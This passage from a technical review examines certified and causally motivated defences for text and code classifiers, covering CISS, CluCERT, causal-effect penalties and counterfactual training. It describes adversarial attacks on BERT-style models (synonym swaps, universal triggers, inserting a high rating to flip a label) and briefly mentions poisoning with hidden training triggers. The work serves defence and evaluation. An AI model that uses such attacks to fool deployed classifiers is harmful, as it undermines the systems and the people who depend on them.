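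A text that fails certification has the wrong label or R̂ ≥ R. When R̂ ≥ R, its penalty is at least m. If γm is at least 1, each of these failures adds at least 1 to the loss, so reducing the loss also lowers an upper bound on the share of failures. Zhao and colleagues chose γ = 4, m = 1 and σ = 1.

To certify a text, the program does the following:

1. It draws 50 noise vectors and notes the most common label.
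2. It draws another 30,000 and counts the votes for that label. Using new draws avoids favouring a label that won the first round by luck.
3. It calculates p_A so that the true share of votes is at least that high with 99.9% confidence.
4. It issues a certificate if p_A > ½ and R ≥ R̂, and otherwise abstains.

Even if all 30,000 votes agree, p_A is only about 0.99977, which gives a radius of 3.5 when σ = 1. Certifying the 25,000 IMDB test reviews took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Jia and colleagues' method took five seconds to certify 1,000 reviews because it requires no sampling.

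### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Zhao and colleagues compared CISS with IBP, applied to a small convolutional network, and with SAFER, an earlier form of randomised smoothing that takes a vote over BERT's predictions on copies of a text with random synonyms. All the methods used Jia and colleagues' list of substitutes, with no limit on the number of swaps. The table shows accuracy in per cent. ASCC, the search over mixtures of synonyms, is used here as an attack.

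| Data | Method | Certified | ASCC attack | Swaps plus paraphrase | Swaps plus other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary BERT | – | 50.09 | – | – |
| | IBP | 83.81 | 84.45 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| | SAFER | 80.63 | 80.63 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| | CISS | 90.58 | 91.72 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| IMDB | Ordinary BERT | – | 5.68 | – | – |
| | IBP | 68.60 | 74.80 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| | SAFER | 69.20 | 69.20 | 66.4 | 66.2 |
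| | CISS | 76.45 | 78.29 | 74.4 | 74.3 |

CISS's certified accuracy was 6.8 points higher than the runner-up's on Yelp and 7.2 points higher on IMDB. The small gap between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under ASCC suggests that the bounds are fairly tight. IBP scored lower on IMDB than Jia and colleagues reported, probably because they used a language model to exclude unnatural swaps at test time and Zhao and colleagues did not.

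CISS uses BERT and IBP does not, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the noise. SAFER also uses BERT, which makes it the fairer comparison. Its certified accuracy equals its accuracy under ASCC on both datasets, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues reused the certified figures instead of running the attack.

CISS also gave up less accuracy on unedited text. As Zhao and colleagues increased SAFER's noise to make it more robust, its accuracy on unedited text fell from 96% to 82%. They attribute this to how SAFER chooses synonyms, which links many unrelated words. When they varied γ in CISS, its certified accuracy stayed close to its accuracy on unedited text, which is the upper limit for certified accuracy.

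The ablations used only 300 draws and 95% confidence, which lowered CISS's score by 0.1 points on Yelp and 1.2 on IMDB. The penalty strongly affects certified accuracy, which fell from 90.47% to 73.38% on Yelp and from 75.25% to 48.13% on IMDB when γ was cut from 4 to 0.25. With a margin of zero, the argument about a ceiling no longer holds, but certified accuracy was still 89.65% on Yelp and 70.26% on IMDB. Changing σ made almost no difference. On Yelp, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ rose from 0.5 to 4.

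### What the causal reading adds

The proof of the certification theorem uses only the noise, the votes and the interval bounds, so the certificates would hold even if style had no influence on labels.

The causal interpretation needs two further assumptions. The noise has to have the same distribution as real differences in style, and the classifier has to respond to it as the label responds to style. Zhao and colleagues offer no evidence for either. During training, the noise comes from a random number generator, so it is independent of both the text and the label. For such noise, p(y | x, n) is the same as p(y | x), and averaging over it simply returns the observed probability:

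∫ p(y | x) p(n) dn = p(y | x)

In the earlier example, a review full of jargon had an observed probability of 0.75 of being negative and an adjusted probability of 0.55. Adding random noise to these reviews leaves 75% of them negative, so a classifier that fits the data well will still learn 0.75. In practice, the noise makes similar texts harder to tell apart, which can weaken the influence of jargon, but it also obscures the review's content.

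The ablation on σ also counts against the causal reading. In back-door adjustment, p(n) describes how common each style is in the real world, so an eightfold change in its spread should normally change the answer. The results stayed stable, which Zhao and colleagues present as an advantage because the encoder adapts to whatever noise the designer chooses. If the encoder can compensate by rescaling its vectors, though, the noise is a design choice rather than an estimate of anything about reviewers.

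CISS can still resist an attack that adds jargon if the list of substitutes pairs the jargon with plainer words, because the penalty then brings the vectors of the paired words together. That protection comes from the list, and ASCC training gets similar protection from its own list without a causal graph.

Zhao and colleagues' best answer is that the causal view led them to smooth in a latent space (the space of the encoder's vectors), so the designer doesn't have to invent a new kind of noise for each attack. An interpretation can be useful even if it's inexact. However, their paper also gives a reason for smoothing there that doesn't involve causation. Gaussian noise needs continuous inputs, and words are discrete.

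They also argue that smoothing in this space removes style effects that unfamiliar attacks could exploit. The last two columns of the table test this claim. One attack paraphrases the text with a different sentence structure and adds irrelevant sentences, and the other repeats and deletes words. Both also swap words, the only kind of attack CISS was trained on. CISS scored highest in every case, but it already had a similar lead on word swaps alone. On Yelp, its accuracy under the two attacks was 9.9 and 7.5 points below its certified accuracy. The drops for IBP, which adds no noise, were similar, at 10.1 and 8.5 points. On IMDB, CISS lost about 2 points and IBP about 1. These results give little sign that the smoothing removed other style effects.

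A better test would plant a known spurious cue and measure how much the smoothed classifier relies on it. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) does something close to this with images of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. It reports that the correlation harms the certified robustness of ordinary randomised smoothing when the data change, and proposes separating causal from non-causal features as a remedy. If adding noise were enough to recover the causal effect, the colour should not have mattered. The result does not directly refute CISS, which adds noise to an encoder's vectors for text rather than to images, but it does contradict the general claim that smoothing removes confounding.

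### An outside test of CISS

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, tested CISS against their own smoothing method. Text-CRS uses a different kind of noise for each of four types of edit: replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words. With BERT and 500 unedited IMDB reviews, CISS had a certified accuracy of 82.4% to 84.8%, depending on the noise level. Text-CRS reached 89.6% at low noise but only 78.8% at high noise, where CISS reached 84.0%. Zhang and colleagues write that their method won in every setting, but their high-noise result contradicts this.

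They then tested on texts that an attack had already altered to fool ordinary BERT. On IMDB reviews altered by the synonym attack TextFooler, CISS certified the right label for 25.6%, compared with 83.8% for SAFER and 84.4% for Text-CRS. On reviews with reordered, inserted or deleted words, CISS's accuracy without certificates ranged from 24.8% to 33.0%. These results conflict with the 74% that Zhao and colleagues reported for their combined attacks on the same dataset.

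The IMDB results do not violate any certificate, because TextFooler chooses its own synonyms, which need not be on the certified list. But they are strange, because random guessing would get half of the reviews right. CISS must have either shared many of BERT's mistakes or often abstained. It did much better on Amazon reviews, with 75.4% under TextFooler and 88.0% on reordered texts, which was higher than Text-CRS. The poor results on IMDB could come from a real weakness with long reviews or a fault in how Zhang and colleagues trained the model, and finding out would require repeating the experiment.

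Zhang and colleagues also object that the radius is a distance between encoder vectors, not a number of words. But the certificate is easy to interpret because it covers any number of swaps from the list.

### Certified text defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to certify large language models that only their owners can retrain. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certified ChatGPT-3.5 using nothing but its answers. Their method first asks a language model to pick out the most important words of a text. It then makes 1,000 copies, in each of which it keeps s of the n remaining words and replaces the others with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning has drifted and takes a vote on the rest. If an attacker changes d words, the share of copies that keep at least one of them is

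Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The certificate requires the winning label to lead every other label by more than 2γΔ. This γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how stable the answer is when synonyms fill the gaps.

For a text of 20 words, with six kept in each copy and γ = 1, changing one word gives Δ = 0.3, so with two labels the winner needs more than 80% of the votes. Changing two words gives Δ = 0.52, and the required lead exceeds 100%, so no certificate is possible. The published guarantees are correspondingly small, covering on average 1.58 changed words on SST-2, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on school maths problems. An earlier method that hides words without replacing them covers 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 respectively.

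Even these numbers may be too high. The proof assumes that dropping an altered word from a copy removes all trace of it, but the method fills the gap with a synonym of that word, so the alteration can still affect the copy. An edit to the original text could also change which words the language model treats as important.

In their 2026 defence, Bouri and colleagues penalise both how steeply a network's output changes and how quickly that steepness varies. If M holds upper limits on the first derivatives and T on the second, a change δ in the input can alter the i-th output by at most

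Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

The first sum is a valid limit by itself, because M applies everywhere in the permitted range. Adding the second can only loosen the guarantee, although penalising T may still help in training. With an LSTM, the method correctly classifies about 76% of all IMDB reviews under PWWS, the dictionary-based synonym attack, compared with about 69% for the best earlier method. This figure cannot be compared with CISS's certified 76.45%, because it measures accuracy under only one attack.

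Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bouri and colleagues use a causal graph or compare their method with CISS. The CISS guarantee covers swaps of every word at once, but only from a fixed list, while the CluCERT guarantee is meant to cover any replacement of one or a few words. CISS therefore remains a strong result for classifiers the size of BERT, but no one has published a test of whether its approach would work for the much larger models of 2026.

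Other recent work certifies models against tampering with their training data. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds noise to both the model's parameters and the test texts to protect against hidden triggers that an attacker planted during training. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) moves from classification to generated text, where changing one word affects the probabilities of all the words after it. It certifies that an attacker cannot force a particular harmful output. A guarantee that the output will never change would be too strict, because many different answers can be harmless.

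## Penalties on the total effect of words and attributes

CEBERT's penalty weakened the influence of every word on its list, including slurs that do make a text abusive. Other researchers penalise the difference between a word's effect on the model's output and its estimated effect on the true label, so a word that does change the label can keep its influence. This method depends on accurate estimates, and the effect of a single word is hard to estimate from ordinary texts.

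### The penalty worked out for "love"

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose adding λ times the following penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (1/m) Σⱼ (f(Xⱼ, 1) − f(Xⱼ, 0) − τⱼ)²

The sum runs over m suspect words. Xⱼ is the text apart from word j, and f(Xⱼ, 1) and f(Xⱼ, 0) are the model's probabilities of the positive label with and without that word. τⱼ is the word's estimated total effect on the true label.

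A word with a small effect can still have a correlation as large as the 18.4 points for "love" in IMDB reviews. Suppose 72% of the reviews with "love" are warm in tone, against 30% of those without it. Among warm reviews, 70% are positive with the word and 67% without it. Among the other reviews, the figures are 33% and 30%. The word adds only three points in either kind of review, yet 59.6% of the reviews that contain it are positive, compared with 41.1% of the rest. Most of that 18.5-point difference comes from the tone.

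A model that treats the whole correlation as the word's own effect raises its probability by 0.184 when "love" appears. Frees and Pollack estimate the word's own effect at 0.029, so the penalty is (0.184 − 0.029)² ≈ 0.024. For a model that ignores the word, the penalty is 0.029² ≈ 0.0008. Matching the effect of "love" is therefore nearly the same as removing it. The difference matters for features with a large effect of their own, such as a rating of "8/10" in the text of a review.

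The formula has a drawback. τ is an average over all texts, but the penalty compares it with the model's response to each text separately. If D is that response, then

E[(D − τ)²] = (E[D] − τ)² + Var(D)

so the penalty also discourages a word from mattering more in some texts than in others. Suppose "love" truly adds 29 points in one review out of ten, where it refers to the film, and nothing elsewhere. The average is 2.9 points. A model that reproduces this pattern exactly pays 0.0076, nine times as much as a model that ignores the word. Comparing only the averages would avoid the problem.

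### Sorting words by hand

Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, used human judgement instead of an estimate. Two students marked a word as causal if replacing it would probably change the label, and as spurious if it correlated with the label but replacing it would make no difference. In "the film directed by Spielberg is incredibly interesting", the word "interesting" is causal and "Spielberg" is spurious. The students agreed on 96% of the words.

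The classifier was logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. A word's weight is its effect on the model's score, so the penalty can act on the weights directly:

penalty = (λ_c/|C|) Σ w_c² + (λ_s/|S|) Σ w_s² + (λ_r/|R|) Σ w_r²

C, S and R are the sets of causal, spurious and remaining words. With a small λ_c and larger λ values for the other two sets, the classifier relies mainly on causal words. In the example, the weight of "Spielberg" fell from 0.874 to 0.290 and that of "interesting" rose from 0.576 to 0.712.

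The test used reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their verdict. The best penalty raised accuracy on edited IMDB reviews from 56.7% to 70.0%, and on edited Kindle book reviews from 41.2% to 64.1%. Accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed. Penalising only the words labelled spurious gave 63.4% on the edited IMDB reviews, about the same as deleting those words. The rest of the gain came from penalising every word outside a list of 362 causal ones, which in effect gives the classifier a list of words that express an opinion.

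Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had already trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones automatically, using estimates of each word's effect as input. Selecting words based on its predictions improved accuracy on the texts that spurious correlations affect most.

### When texts reveal an effect

To estimate a word's effect on the label from existing texts, the researcher has to adjust for every confounder of the two. There must also be *overlap*, meaning that texts alike in everything the researcher adjusts for occur both with and without the word.

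These conditions conflict in text because adjusting for more of the text captures more common causes but leaves fewer comparable texts. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) consider an extreme case, the effect of an email's politeness on how soon it gets a reply. The full text of an email determines whether it is polite, so two emails with the same text cannot differ in politeness.

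Their solution discards whatever doesn't help predict the outcome. A network predicts the outcome for each email twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude, and they adjust only for these two predictions. They prove that this recovers the direct effect of politeness under three assumptions: the text contains all the common causes, readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and there is overlap after ignoring the parts of the text that reflect only the tone. Researchers can use the predictions to check the overlap, but not to check whether a common cause is missing.

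*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) warns that an approximate description of the surrounding text may leave out something relevant and so bias the estimate. The effect also depends on which surrounding texts it is averaged over. On average, adding "love" to every review may change the labels by a different amount than removing it from the reviews that already contain it.

IMDB labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so each reviewer's opinion is an unmeasured confounder. Adjusting for the other words in the review removes the opinion's influence only to the extent that those words reveal it.

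### Estimated effects for whole attributes

*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) applies the penalty to attributes of a text, such as the race of a tweet's author. Its method, AutoACER, estimates each attribute's effect on the label, so nobody has to decide beforehand which attributes are spurious. It then trains the classifier to change its prediction by the estimated amount when the text is rewritten to change the attribute.

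They prove that the attribute's effect on the label can be found when annotators base the label only on the text and one can generate texts with the attribute changed. The guarantee does not cover data in which the label comes first and shapes the text, as when a reviewer picks a star rating before writing the review. It also fails in some cases where a hidden variable influences both the attribute and the label.

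The table shows how their estimates changed as the spurious correlation became stronger. The first two rows come from artificial sentences with a hidden confounder, and the third from real tweets labelled by sentiment. "Agreement" is the share of texts in which the spurious attribute matches the hidden confounder or, for the tweets, the label.

| Attribute | True effect | 50% agreement | 70% | 90% | 99% |
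|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Genuine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Author's race | Presumably 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The estimates are worst where the correlation is strongest, which is also where a classifier most needs correcting. Kumar and colleagues respond with a theorem for linear classifiers. In the simplest case, with one genuine and one spurious attribute, the penalty selects the right classifier if the genuine attribute has the larger estimate. But on the artificial sentences, the spurious attribute already has the larger estimate at 70% agreement, so this result cannot explain why AutoACER still worked well there. It even worked when they set the spurious attribute's effect to 1.

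The published formula suggests another explanation. It subtracts the output for the rewritten text from the output for the original, whichever of the two has the attribute. If the attribute raises the output by d, the difference is d for texts that have it and −d for texts that lack it, but the target is τ in both cases. With equal numbers of each, the average penalty is

½(d − τ)² + ½(−d − τ)² = d² + τ²

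This is smallest at d = 0, whatever τ is. As written, the penalty removes the attribute's influence even if the estimate is badly wrong, and it would do the same to a genuine attribute. The code may handle the sign differently, but the formula would explain the unexpected robustness.

On the tweets, AutoACER's classifier responded less to changes of race than any competing classifier, but its average accuracy across groups was no better than with ordinary training. A competing classifier trained on edited copies was more accurate, but it responded to race even more than the ordinary classifier did. A classifier can therefore be more accurate under distribution shift without relying less on the spurious attribute.

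### Correcting the estimate

The simplest way to estimate a word's effect is to train a model g on the labels and average g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) over the texts. If g has absorbed the spurious correlation, so has the estimate. Bansal and Sharma therefore add a correction based on the model's errors:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0)] + (1/n) Σᵢ α(Zᵢ)(Yᵢ − g(Zᵢ))

Zᵢ is the whole text and Yᵢ is its label. If p is the probability that the word appears, given the rest of the text, α is 1/p when the word is present and −1/(1 − p) when it is absent. Unusual texts, such as a cheerful comment that contains "kill", therefore get more weight. But when p = 0.01, a text that contains the word has a weight of 100, so a small error in p can ruin the estimate.

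To avoid estimating p, they learn α directly. The Riesz representation theorem guarantees a function α such that, for any suitable function a,

E[a(X, 1) − a(X, 0)] = E[α(Z) a(Z)]

The mean squared distance between a guess a and the true α is E[α²] − 2E[αa] + E[a²]. The first term does not depend on the guess, and the theorem replaces the second with something computable. The best guess is therefore the one that minimises

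E[a(Z)² − 2(a(X, 1) − a(X, 0))]

Bansal and Sharma tested this on online comments with an artificial marker whose effect on the label they had set. With an effect of 50 points and only 1% overlap, BERT's estimate was off by 1.4 points with the learned α, 20.4 points without a correction and 47.3 points with weights based on p. The advantage depended on the model, and with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the learned α left an error of 15.6 points.

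An accurate estimate can also reproduce the annotators' prejudices. In the same collection of comments, "gay" had an estimated effect of 22.3 points on the toxic label and "racist" only 14.6. Bansal and Sharma say the figure for "gay" may reflect annotator bias, and they suggest setting the target to zero in such cases.

For their main results, they replaced the penalty with training on copies of the examples, to make optimisation easier. In these copies, they had added or removed the feature and adjusted the label to fit its estimated effect. On IMDB reviews that contain a numerical rating, the feature was a high rating (7, 8 or 9), with an estimated effect of 52.5 points. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent for four groups, which combine the two labels with the presence or absence of a high rating.

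| Training | All reviews | Average of four groups | Negative reviews with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 56.3 | 5.8 |
| Target: estimated effect | 89.4 | 63.4 | 15.3 |
| Target: zero effect | 89.3 | 68.0 | 33.3 |
| Rating deleted | 78.7 | 76.8 | 79.4 |

Matching the estimated effect beat ordinary training without reducing overall accuracy, but a target of zero did even better on the groups. On two toxicity datasets, the estimated effect beat a target of zero by less than half a point on the group average. These experiments therefore give little evidence that the size of the estimate matters. Even the classifier trained towards zero must have relied heavily on the rating, because a classifier that never saw the rating got more than twice as many of the misleading reviews right.

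### How reliable the figure for "love" is

Frees and Pollack built on this work with CausalSent, which uses the RieszNet design. One language model feeds two output layers, one for the label and one for α. To check its estimates, they added the word "artichoke" to the start of some reviews and changed labels to give the word a known effect of ±25 or ±50 points. When they trained both layers together, the average error was between 2.4 and 11.2 points.

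For "love", they preferred a version that alternates between the two tasks because its results were more stable. Its average error on the artificial data was 5.0 to 12.5 points, larger than the 2.9-point effect they estimated for "love". The published range of 2.3 to 3.4 points covers only runs with different weights on the penalty. Errors may be smaller for small effects, but they tested no effects below 25 points. In a random sample of reviews, most uses of "love" in the positive reviews did not refer to the film, which supports the view that the effect is small.

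The design that classified best, with 87.4% accuracy, was also unsuited to estimating effects. It used a multi-layer output network for the label and left part of the language model trainable. In the "artichoke" tests, such an output network estimated a true effect of 50 points as 3 points, and training the language model produced impossible estimates of more than 100 points. When Frees and Pollack applied CausalSent to online comments without retuning it, it overestimated effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

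They report errors of 10% to 22% of the true effect, smaller than the 31% to 59% that Bansal and Sharma found with DistilBERT. But the datasets differ, and Bansal and Sharma's errors with BERT were between 2% and 27% at the same low overlap.

### Retraining the last layer

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) proposes CCR, which works on 128 or 150 internal features of BERT and needs no list of words or estimate of their effects. The first stage trains the model with a penalty that makes these features uncorrelated. The second retrains only the last layer, with a loss that gives more weight to the kinds of examples the first model tended to get wrong. This loss also includes a causal term meant to favour features that are both necessary and sufficient, so that the prediction is right with the feature and wrong without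 it.

The standard lower bound on the probability that a feature is necessary and sufficient for the right label is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the probability of that label with the feature and p₀ is the probability without it. The published formula is p₁ − (1 − p₀). If dropping a feature lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, the standard bound is 0.05, but the published formula gives 0.75. As written, the term rewards a classifier for still predicting the right label when any single feature is removed. That may be useful, but it does not identify causal features.

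CCR raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 75.2% on MNLI and from 57.4% to 70.7% on CivilComments, while average accuracy fell by 1.7 and 2.6 points. The best earlier methods that need no group labels reached 73.4% and 69.3%. It is unclear how much the causal term contributed to these gains. Zhou and Zhu tested it separately on restaurant reviews rewritten in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare, where the style correlated with the rating. Adding it to the rest of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 87.0% to 88.7%. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 231 reviews, so the gain is about four more reviews classified correctly in a single training run.

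### What a wrong estimate does to a penalty

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) compares several penalties on the weights of linear models. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. A causal-effect penalty divides each squared weight by the feature's estimated effect, which heavily penalises weight on features whose estimated effect is near zero. Kumar and colleagues use the same form in their theorem.

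Suppose, for example, that the label is the sum of two independent genuine features, Y = U₁ + U₂, and that a spurious feature S equals (U₁ + U₂)/√2 in the training data. Many sets of weights fit these data perfectly, so even a weak penalty determines which set is learned. Under the causal-effect penalty, S gets the weight √2 τ_S/(τ_S + τ_U), where τ_S and τ_U are the estimated effects of S and of each genuine feature.

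| Penalty | Weight on each genuine feature | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| L2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Causal effect, estimates 1 and 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Causal effect, estimates 0.29 and 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

L1 regularisation moves all the weight to the spurious feature, S, because it penalises one weight of 1.41 less than two weights of 1. With good effect estimates, the causal penalty almost eliminates the weight on S. With the estimates that Kumar and colleagues obtained at 99% agreement, the model relies on S more than it does under plain L2.

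Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. All the penalties worked when the spurious feature was correlated only with genuine features that the researcher had already identified. When it was also correlated with unidentified ones, only the causal-effect penalty worked. But they had set the effects by hand, at 0.001 for the spurious feature and 1 for all the others, so the simulations show that the penalty works if one already knows which feature is spurious.

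They also state that L2 and causal penalties can never increase the weight on a spurious feature, which is not true in general. With enough varied data, a model without a penalty can learn to give the feature no weight, and adding L2 will then move some weight to it from correlated genuine features. In their own simulations, L2 increased the model's dependence on the spurious feature.

Results on real data were mixed. The MNLI data was arranged so that every contradiction in the training set contained a negation, while in the test set the entailed pairs contained one instead. Penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation also harmed the model's predictions. In small neural networks, the penalties failed even in the easy case that linear models had handled, because a network can shrink the penalised weights in its first layer and compensate in later layers. Penalties on the output,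 like the one worked out for "love", cannot be offset this way, so this failure does not directly apply to them.

### Tested under shift but not under attack

None of these papers reports accuracy under an adversarial attack, so the bearing of their methods on adversarial fragility is untested.

| Work | Test under distribution shift | Test under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reviews edited to reverse the verdict | None |
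| Kumar and colleagues | Groups where the correlation fails | None |
| Bansal and Sharma | Groups where the correlation fails | None |
| Frees and Pollack | None | None |
| Zhou and Zhu | Worst-group accuracy | None |
| Hong and colleagues | Test data with the correlation removed or reversed | None |

CausalSent measures the effect of "love" by putting the word in front of a text and recording how the prediction changes. A universal trigger also changes the prediction by being put in front of a text, so penalising large changes should weaken "love" as a trigger. An attacker could still use any word that the penalty does not cover.

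A classifier that matches true effects also remains open to attacks that use informative features. If a high rating raises the predicted probability by 52.5 percentage points, adding "9/10" to almost any negative review will make the prediction positive. As with the trigger "bad bad bad", the attack succeeds only if readers would still call the review negative.

The edited reviews that Wang and colleagues used test the opposite of adversarial robustness, because the edits change the correct label and the classifier must change its prediction to match. Their penalty may even help an attacker who swaps synonyms. When they penalised all non-causal words on IMDB, the 30 largest weights all belonged to causal words such as "boring" and "wonderful". If an attacker replaces those words with synonyms the classifier has seldom seen, the classifier has less evidence from other words to rely on.

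## Training for the same answer on edited copies

A penalty that matches a word's effect requires an estimate of how much the word should change the prediction. If the word should have no effect, a simpler method is to edit the supposedly spurious part of a training text, leave the rest alone, and penalise the model if its answer changes. Researchers have applied this to text classifiers, models that read code, and models that score chatbot answers. The training often helps, but few experiments check whether other edits would work as well as causal ones.

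### Two kinds of copy

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, use a book review as their example. It is negative because of "boring", but "free" is also more common in the negative reviews of their dataset. An editor can change either word:

| Text | Label | Changed part |
|---|---|---|
| This was a free book that sounded boring to me | Negative | None |
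| This was a new book that sounded boring to me | Negative | Spurious |
| This was a free book that sounded interesting to me | Positive | Causal |

An *invariance penalty* compares the model's outputs for the first two texts. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds the third text to the training data with its new label. A loss that uses both kinds of copy is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ℓ(f(xᵢᶜ), yᵢᶜ) + λ D(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢˢ)) ]

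Here xᵢˢ is the copy with the spurious part changed, xᵢᶜ is the copy with the causal part changed, and yᵢᶜ is its new label. D measures the difference between the network's outputs for two texts, or between its internal representations of them.

Suppose a linear classifier gives "free" a weight of −1.4, "boring" −2.6 and "interesting" 0.7, and ignores all other words. (Wang and Culotta report weights of about this size.) It gives the original a 0.02 probability of being positive and the copy without "free" a probability of 0.07. The squared difference is only 0.003, so a penalty on probabilities is almost zero even though the classifier relies heavily on "free". That reliance makes it misclassify the third text, which it gives a 0.33 probability of being positive, for a cross-entropy loss of 1.10. An invariance penalty works better on raw scores, because the original and the copy differ by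 1.4 however one-sided the rest of the review is.

This loss uses causal knowledge only in the choice of edits. If xᵢˢ is instead a copy with its word vectors shifted slightly in the direction that most changes the model's output, the last term becomes the penalty in SMART, which has no causal motivation.

### Antonyms and masked words

Wang and Culotta produce the label-changing copies automatically. They first train a classifier and list the words with large weights. For each word, they search the training data for two texts with opposite labels that are nearly identical except for that word, such as "an amazing book" and "a boring book". If they find a close enough match, they treat the word as causal. They then replace all the causal words in each text with antonyms and reverse the label. Human annotators agreed that 27 of the 32 words this search found for film reviews were causal.

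The test used reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. On long IMDB reviews, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.4% with the automatic word list, and to 85.7% with a list of 282 words chosen by people. On the original reviews, it fell from 81.6% to 74.2% with the automatic list and 77.3% with the human-chosen one. Wang and Culotta attribute this loss to the weaker influence of spurious words, which still help on the original data. But training on copies that people had written gave 86.9% on the edited reviews and 81.8% on the originals, with no loss. Clumsy antonyms are therefore a more likely cause of most of the loss.

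The gain also came from giving causal words more weight, not only from removing spurious cues. In the long reviews that the new classifier corrected, the weights of causal words grew by a total of 1.89 per review, while those of other words shrank by 0.73. On single sentences, the shrinkage was larger than the growth. The word "free" kept about two thirds of its weight, going from −1.41 to −0.92.

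In *C2L*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2022) try to choose the causal words more carefully. They start with the words to which the classifier's loss is most sensitive. BERT proposes four replacements for each word, and the classifier labels the resulting sentences. If the labels are evenly split between the classes, the word counts as causal. In a review that says celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs, sensitivity alone picks "celebrity", while this test picks "not". The labels come from the same biased classifier the method is meant to correct, but a decision based on four sentences depends less on any single mistake.

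C2L then makes two copies. In x⁻ it masks the causal word, so that nobody could tell the label, and in x⁺ it masks some other word. With d as the distance between BERT's representations of two texts, the extra loss is

max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻))

The loss pulls the harmless copy towards the original and pushes the other copy away. On edited IMDB reviews, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.6%. Masking the most sensitive word, with the same loss but without the four-sentence test, gave 91.9%. The 0.7-point difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between training runs.

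The choice of words mattered more when the test texts came from a different source. Across eight such tests, average accuracy was 82.7% for ordinary BERT, 82.6% for the method that chooses the most sensitive words, and 84.4% for C2L. The last two methods differ only in how they choose the words, so this is fairly good evidence that the choice matters under distribution shift. A comparison with random masking under the same loss would have made the evidence stronger. Choi and colleagues compared C2L with a method that masks arbitrary words and has a language model fill them in, which averaged 82.9%, but that method also uses a different loss.

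A later paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (2025), selects words by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. Neither Wang and Culotta nor Choi and colleagues tested their classifiers with adversarial attacks.

### Renamed variables in computer code

Computer code suits this kind of training better than prose does, because some edits provably preserve the right answer. Take a function in the language C that stores a user's text:

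| Version | Code | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `char buf[16]; strcpy(buf, input);` | No |
| Renamed | `char total[16]; strcpy(total, input);` | No |
| Repaired | `char buf[16]; snprintf(buf, 16, "%s", input);` | Yes |

The original reserves space for 16 characters and copies the input without checking its length, so a longer input overwrites other memory. Renaming the variable doesn't change this, because the compiler replaces the name with a memory location. The repaired version keeps the original name but limits the length. A model that looks for security flaws should give the same answer for the original and renamed versions, and a different answer for the repaired one.

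A model can still learn to rely on names. If one software project has many known flaws and its programmers often name variables `buf`, the name will predict a flaw. The project is then a confounder, like the type of reviewer in the graph for film reviews. Names also carry useful information, since programmers choose them to describe what a variable is for. A model that can work out what the code does doesn't need them, but a weaker model may lose accuracy if it has to ignore them.

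*A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the fragility of code models to such spurious features. Its method, CausalCode, first generates edited programs, called intervention examples, to break the correlations. It then adds a regulariser so that the model learns invariant representations that prioritise causal features over spurious ones. In the general loss, D compares the network's internal representations instead of only its final answers.

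CausalCode made CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two relatives of BERT for programming languages, more robust than the best earlier methods did in tests on four tasks: finding defects, classifying what a program does, translating between programming languages and repairing faulty code. This supports the claim that a causally motivated method can make code models harder to fool. However, the gain could also come simply from seeing many renamed programs, so the most informative baseline would be the same model trained on random renamings.

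Strict invariance suits the first two tasks better than the others. If someone renames `buf` to `total`, a translated or repaired program should normally use the new name too, and a model could not reproduce that name from a representation that had lost it entirely. For translation and repair, the outputs for the original and renamed programs should differ only by the renaming.

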